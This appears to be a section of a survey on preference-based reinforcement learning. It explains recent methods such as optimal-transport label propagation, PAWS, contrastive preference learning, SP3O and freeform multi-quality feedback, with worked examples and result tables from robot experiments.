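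Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of answers to ten per task in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method works on recorded runs and has three steps.

1. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities converts each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar movements get similar lists.
2. An optimal transport algorithm matches the unlabelled clips to the labelled ones, keeping the total distance between matched clips as small as possible. A clip can be partly matched to several others.
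3. The agent labels each new pair by checking whether it matches the labelled pairs better in the same order or in reverse.

Suppose the judge preferred clip A to clip B, and the agent wants to label a new pair, X and Y. The matching gives a weight of 0.4 to A with X and to B with Y, and a weight of 0.1 to A with Y and to B with X. Preferring X to Y scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and preferring Y to X scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the agent labels X as preferred. The difference of 0.15 is 60% of the largest possible value, 0.25. The agent discards labels whose scores fall below a chosen threshold.

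The researchers tested the method on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots and on four simulated robot-arm tasks. The labels came from a simulated judge, except in one hopping dataset, where they came from people. For the walking and hopping datasets, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Training signal | Locomotion score | Robot-arm success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
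| Ten answers, plus labels from the reward network (SURF) | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| Ten answers, plus labels from matched videos | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

SURF did badly on the hopping robot, probably because a reward network trained on ten answers produced many wrong labels and then learned from them. Without any extra labels, the agent needed about 50 to 100 answers on the locomotion tasks and about 1,000 on the arm tasks to match the true reward.

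### Whole clips or single steps?

All these agents fit the reward to whole clips but use it one step at a time. In *PAWS* (2026), Taranovic, Celik and colleagues argue that this mismatch severely limits learning, because the estimated rewards can add up to the right total for a clip even when they are wrong for individual steps.

Their agent therefore uses only the totals. It first fits an advantage function $\hat A$ to the comparisons, on the assumption that judges respond to segment regret. It then imitates the recorded clips, giving more weight to better ones. For a clip $\tau$ with total advantage $\hat A(\tau)$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

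$$\sum_{\tau} \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right) \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how selective the agent is. On the running map, clips A and B have total advantages of 0 and −3. The agent gives A about 20 times as much weight as B when $\lambda = 1$, and about 2.7 times as much when $\lambda = 3$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent learns from only a few clips.

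The researchers choose $\lambda$ by fixing the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For clips A and B, the effective sample size is 1.1 clips with $\lambda = 1$ and 1.6 with $\lambda = 3$. For the robot-arm tasks, they set it to 10% of the data.

The example also shows a drawback, since the first two moves in clip B are the same good moves as in clip A but get B's low weight. The method works best if the quality of behaviour stays roughly constant within a clip. The experiments suited it in this respect because the recordings came from four policies that ranged from poor to expert. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when mistakes are scattered at random.

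The method was tested on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The simulated judge picked the clip whose actions an expert policy was more likely to take, so its answers depended on the relative quality of the actions rather than on summed reward. The table gives the average success rates.

| Method | 50 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings without using the answers | 46.2% | 57.3% |
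| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Fitting an advantage and using it as the reward for each step | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer, which reads each clip as a sequence | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| *PAWS* | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| The same with single-step weights | 40% | 67% |

Comparing the last two rows tests the argument most directly, because they differ only in whether the agent weights whole clips or single steps. *PAWS* had a clear lead over the other methods with 500 answers but almost none with 50. On four simulated locomotion tasks, one of its two versions had the highest return with either number of answers.

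Longer clips made the mismatch worse. With single-step weights, performance fell sharply as clips grew from one step to about 16 and then stayed low, while *PAWS* was much more stable. In another test, the researchers fitted the advantage function to 64-step clips, then updated the policy using pieces of 64 steps or fewer. Success fell from 78.2% with 64-step pieces to 75.8% with 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

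Ten people outside the research team then compared 50 pairs for each of two tasks, and each trained agent learned from one person's answers. On the door-opening task, *PAWS* succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for plain imitation. On the button-pressing task, it succeeded 56% to 57% of the time, a significant improvement over plain imitation (45%) but not over the other preference methods.

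Few of these studies use independent judges. *CLARIFY* (2025) compared 1.5-second clips of simulated robot arms, and its authors gave the 100 human answers collected per run. Adikari and colleagues also did the judging in their human test, where two judges gave 200 answers each. One asked for fast running and got long, bounding strides, while the other asked for calm movement and got a low crouch. *Residual Reward Models* used five volunteer judges, who had a short practice round and never labelled the same run twice.

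### Learning without a reward function

Some methods avoid dividing up the reward by not fitting one. Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It assumes that judges respond to segment regret and that the best policy includes some randomness, taking better actions more often. The advantage of an action is then proportional to the logarithm of its probability, so the policy itself predicts the judge's answers:

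$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left[\sum_A \log \pi(a \mid s) - \sum_B \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]}}.$$

Each sum runs over the steps of one clip, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Clips A and B on the map differ only in the last move, which goes right along the road in A and down into the mud in B. The shared moves cancel. With $\alpha = 1$, if the judge picks A 19 times out of 20, the best fit is a policy that, from that cell, goes right 19 times as often as it goes down. The agent has learned how to act there without estimating the penalty for mud or planning a route.

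Assmus and colleagues propose SP3O, another method without a reward function, for an agent that keeps collecting new clips. The agent asks for many answers about each pair and estimates the gap between the clips from the share of answers that favours each one. If 47 out of 50 answers favour clip A, for example, the gap is $\ln(47/3) \approx 2.75$. The agent then makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, with a limit on how far the policy can change in one update.

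The judge in this method adds an estimate of what will happen after the clip, which may be wrong by up to $\nu$. Suppose she watches a total of $N$ steps per update, in clips of $L$ steps, and the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. With probability $1 - \delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

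The first term grows with clip length because there are fewer clips when each is longer. The second term shrinks because the judge's guess about the future is discounted more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\nu = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is lowest for clips of 23 steps when $N$ is 10,000 and 36 steps when $N$ is 100,000. In simulations of a running robot, the best clip length also increased with the number of steps shown.

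Assmus and colleagues used simulated judges and three simulated robots to compare SP3O with three other methods that don't fit a reward, all of which compared whole trajectories. On the longest episodes, SP3O earned the most reward per step on all three robots, for at least one of the clip lengths tested. In a test on making a language model's output less toxic, SP3O did better than one other method and about as well as another.

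These results required 4.5 million simulated answers. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, the agent compares 900 pairs per update, with 50 answers per pair and 100 updates. Human judges would need about 5,000 hours to give that many answers at four seconds each. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method is practical only where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using written rules or another AI system as the judge.

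They argue against fitting a reward because it adds another network to train and store, and that network may overfit the answers or give wrong values when the policy reaches new situations. The Pong agent that never scored is an example of such wrong values. The argument about single steps in *PAWS* is another objection, although that method still fits a function to the answers before it trains the policy.

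The main argument for keeping a reward is that the agent needs less human feedback, because it can practise on episodes that no judge has seen. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. A reward also remains useful for planning when the map changes.

Direct comparisons between fitting a reward and learning without one give mixed results. With ten answers per task, Luu and colleagues found that fitting a reward scored 65.3 on locomotion and contrastive preference learning scored 26.8. On the robot-arm tasks, contrastive preference learning did better, with a success rate of 42.4% against 31.0%. In the tests for *PAWS*, using a fitted advantage as the reward led by 6 percentage points with 50 answers and by 3 with 500. SP3O was compared only with methods that also did without a reward.

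### Real robot arms

Luu and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, which had to lift a banana and open a drawer. They recorded 50 remote-controlled runs of each task, half of them successful. One person then compared five pairs of video clips for the banana task and ten for the drawer task. The agent labelled another 2,000 to 3,000 pairs. The table shows success rates over ten attempts.

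| Method | Lift the banana | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 20% | 40% |
| Reward from the human answers only | 50% | 50% |
| Reward from human answers and matched videos | 80% | 70% |

With only ten attempts per task, the full method had three more successes than the human answers alone on the banana task and two more on the drawer task. The learned rewards were consistent with this difference. In one failed run, the reward fitted only to the human answers gave high values to the failed behaviour, while the full method's reward clearly separated failure from success.

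Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, question whether people should give a single overall verdict. In one of their tasks, a robot must move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. One run may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another may use the spatula but drop the toast. People find it hard to say which is better overall, so their answers are noisy. The researchers think short clips make this worse because two clips may show different stages of a task, so they show people complete runs instead.

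In their method, judges name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and say which of two runs is better on each. A single reward network takes a video and the name of a quality as input, and learns to score the run on that quality using the Bradley–Terry rule. The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded actions given the scores of the run they came from. To get good behaviour, the researchers give the policy high scores for every quality as input.

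They tested this method on a real robot arm with four tasks: putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. With 20 trials per method, it did 38 percentage points better on average than the next best method. The baselines included one that learned from single overall verdicts and trained its policy in the same way. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, the gap was much smaller, with success rates of 84% and 79%.

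For the toast task, judges compared 295 pairs of runs and gave 1,477 verdicts, about five per pair, under 41 labels. Each verdict took roughly half as long as a single overall verdict, because the judge watched the videos once and answered several questions. A pair with five verdicts still takes longer to judge than a pair with one.

The table-setting task also shows the credit problem on a real robot. In one run, the reward learned from overall verdicts jumped near the end, when the robot had not completed any important part of the task. The rewards for separate qualities rose when the robot placed the plates, the cup and the cutlery.

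The researchers collected judgments in several rounds, and the judges' standards changed as the robot improved. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the judges first looked at whether each fold happened at all. Once it could fold reliably, they began to judge wrinkles and alignment, which they had not mentioned in the early rounds.
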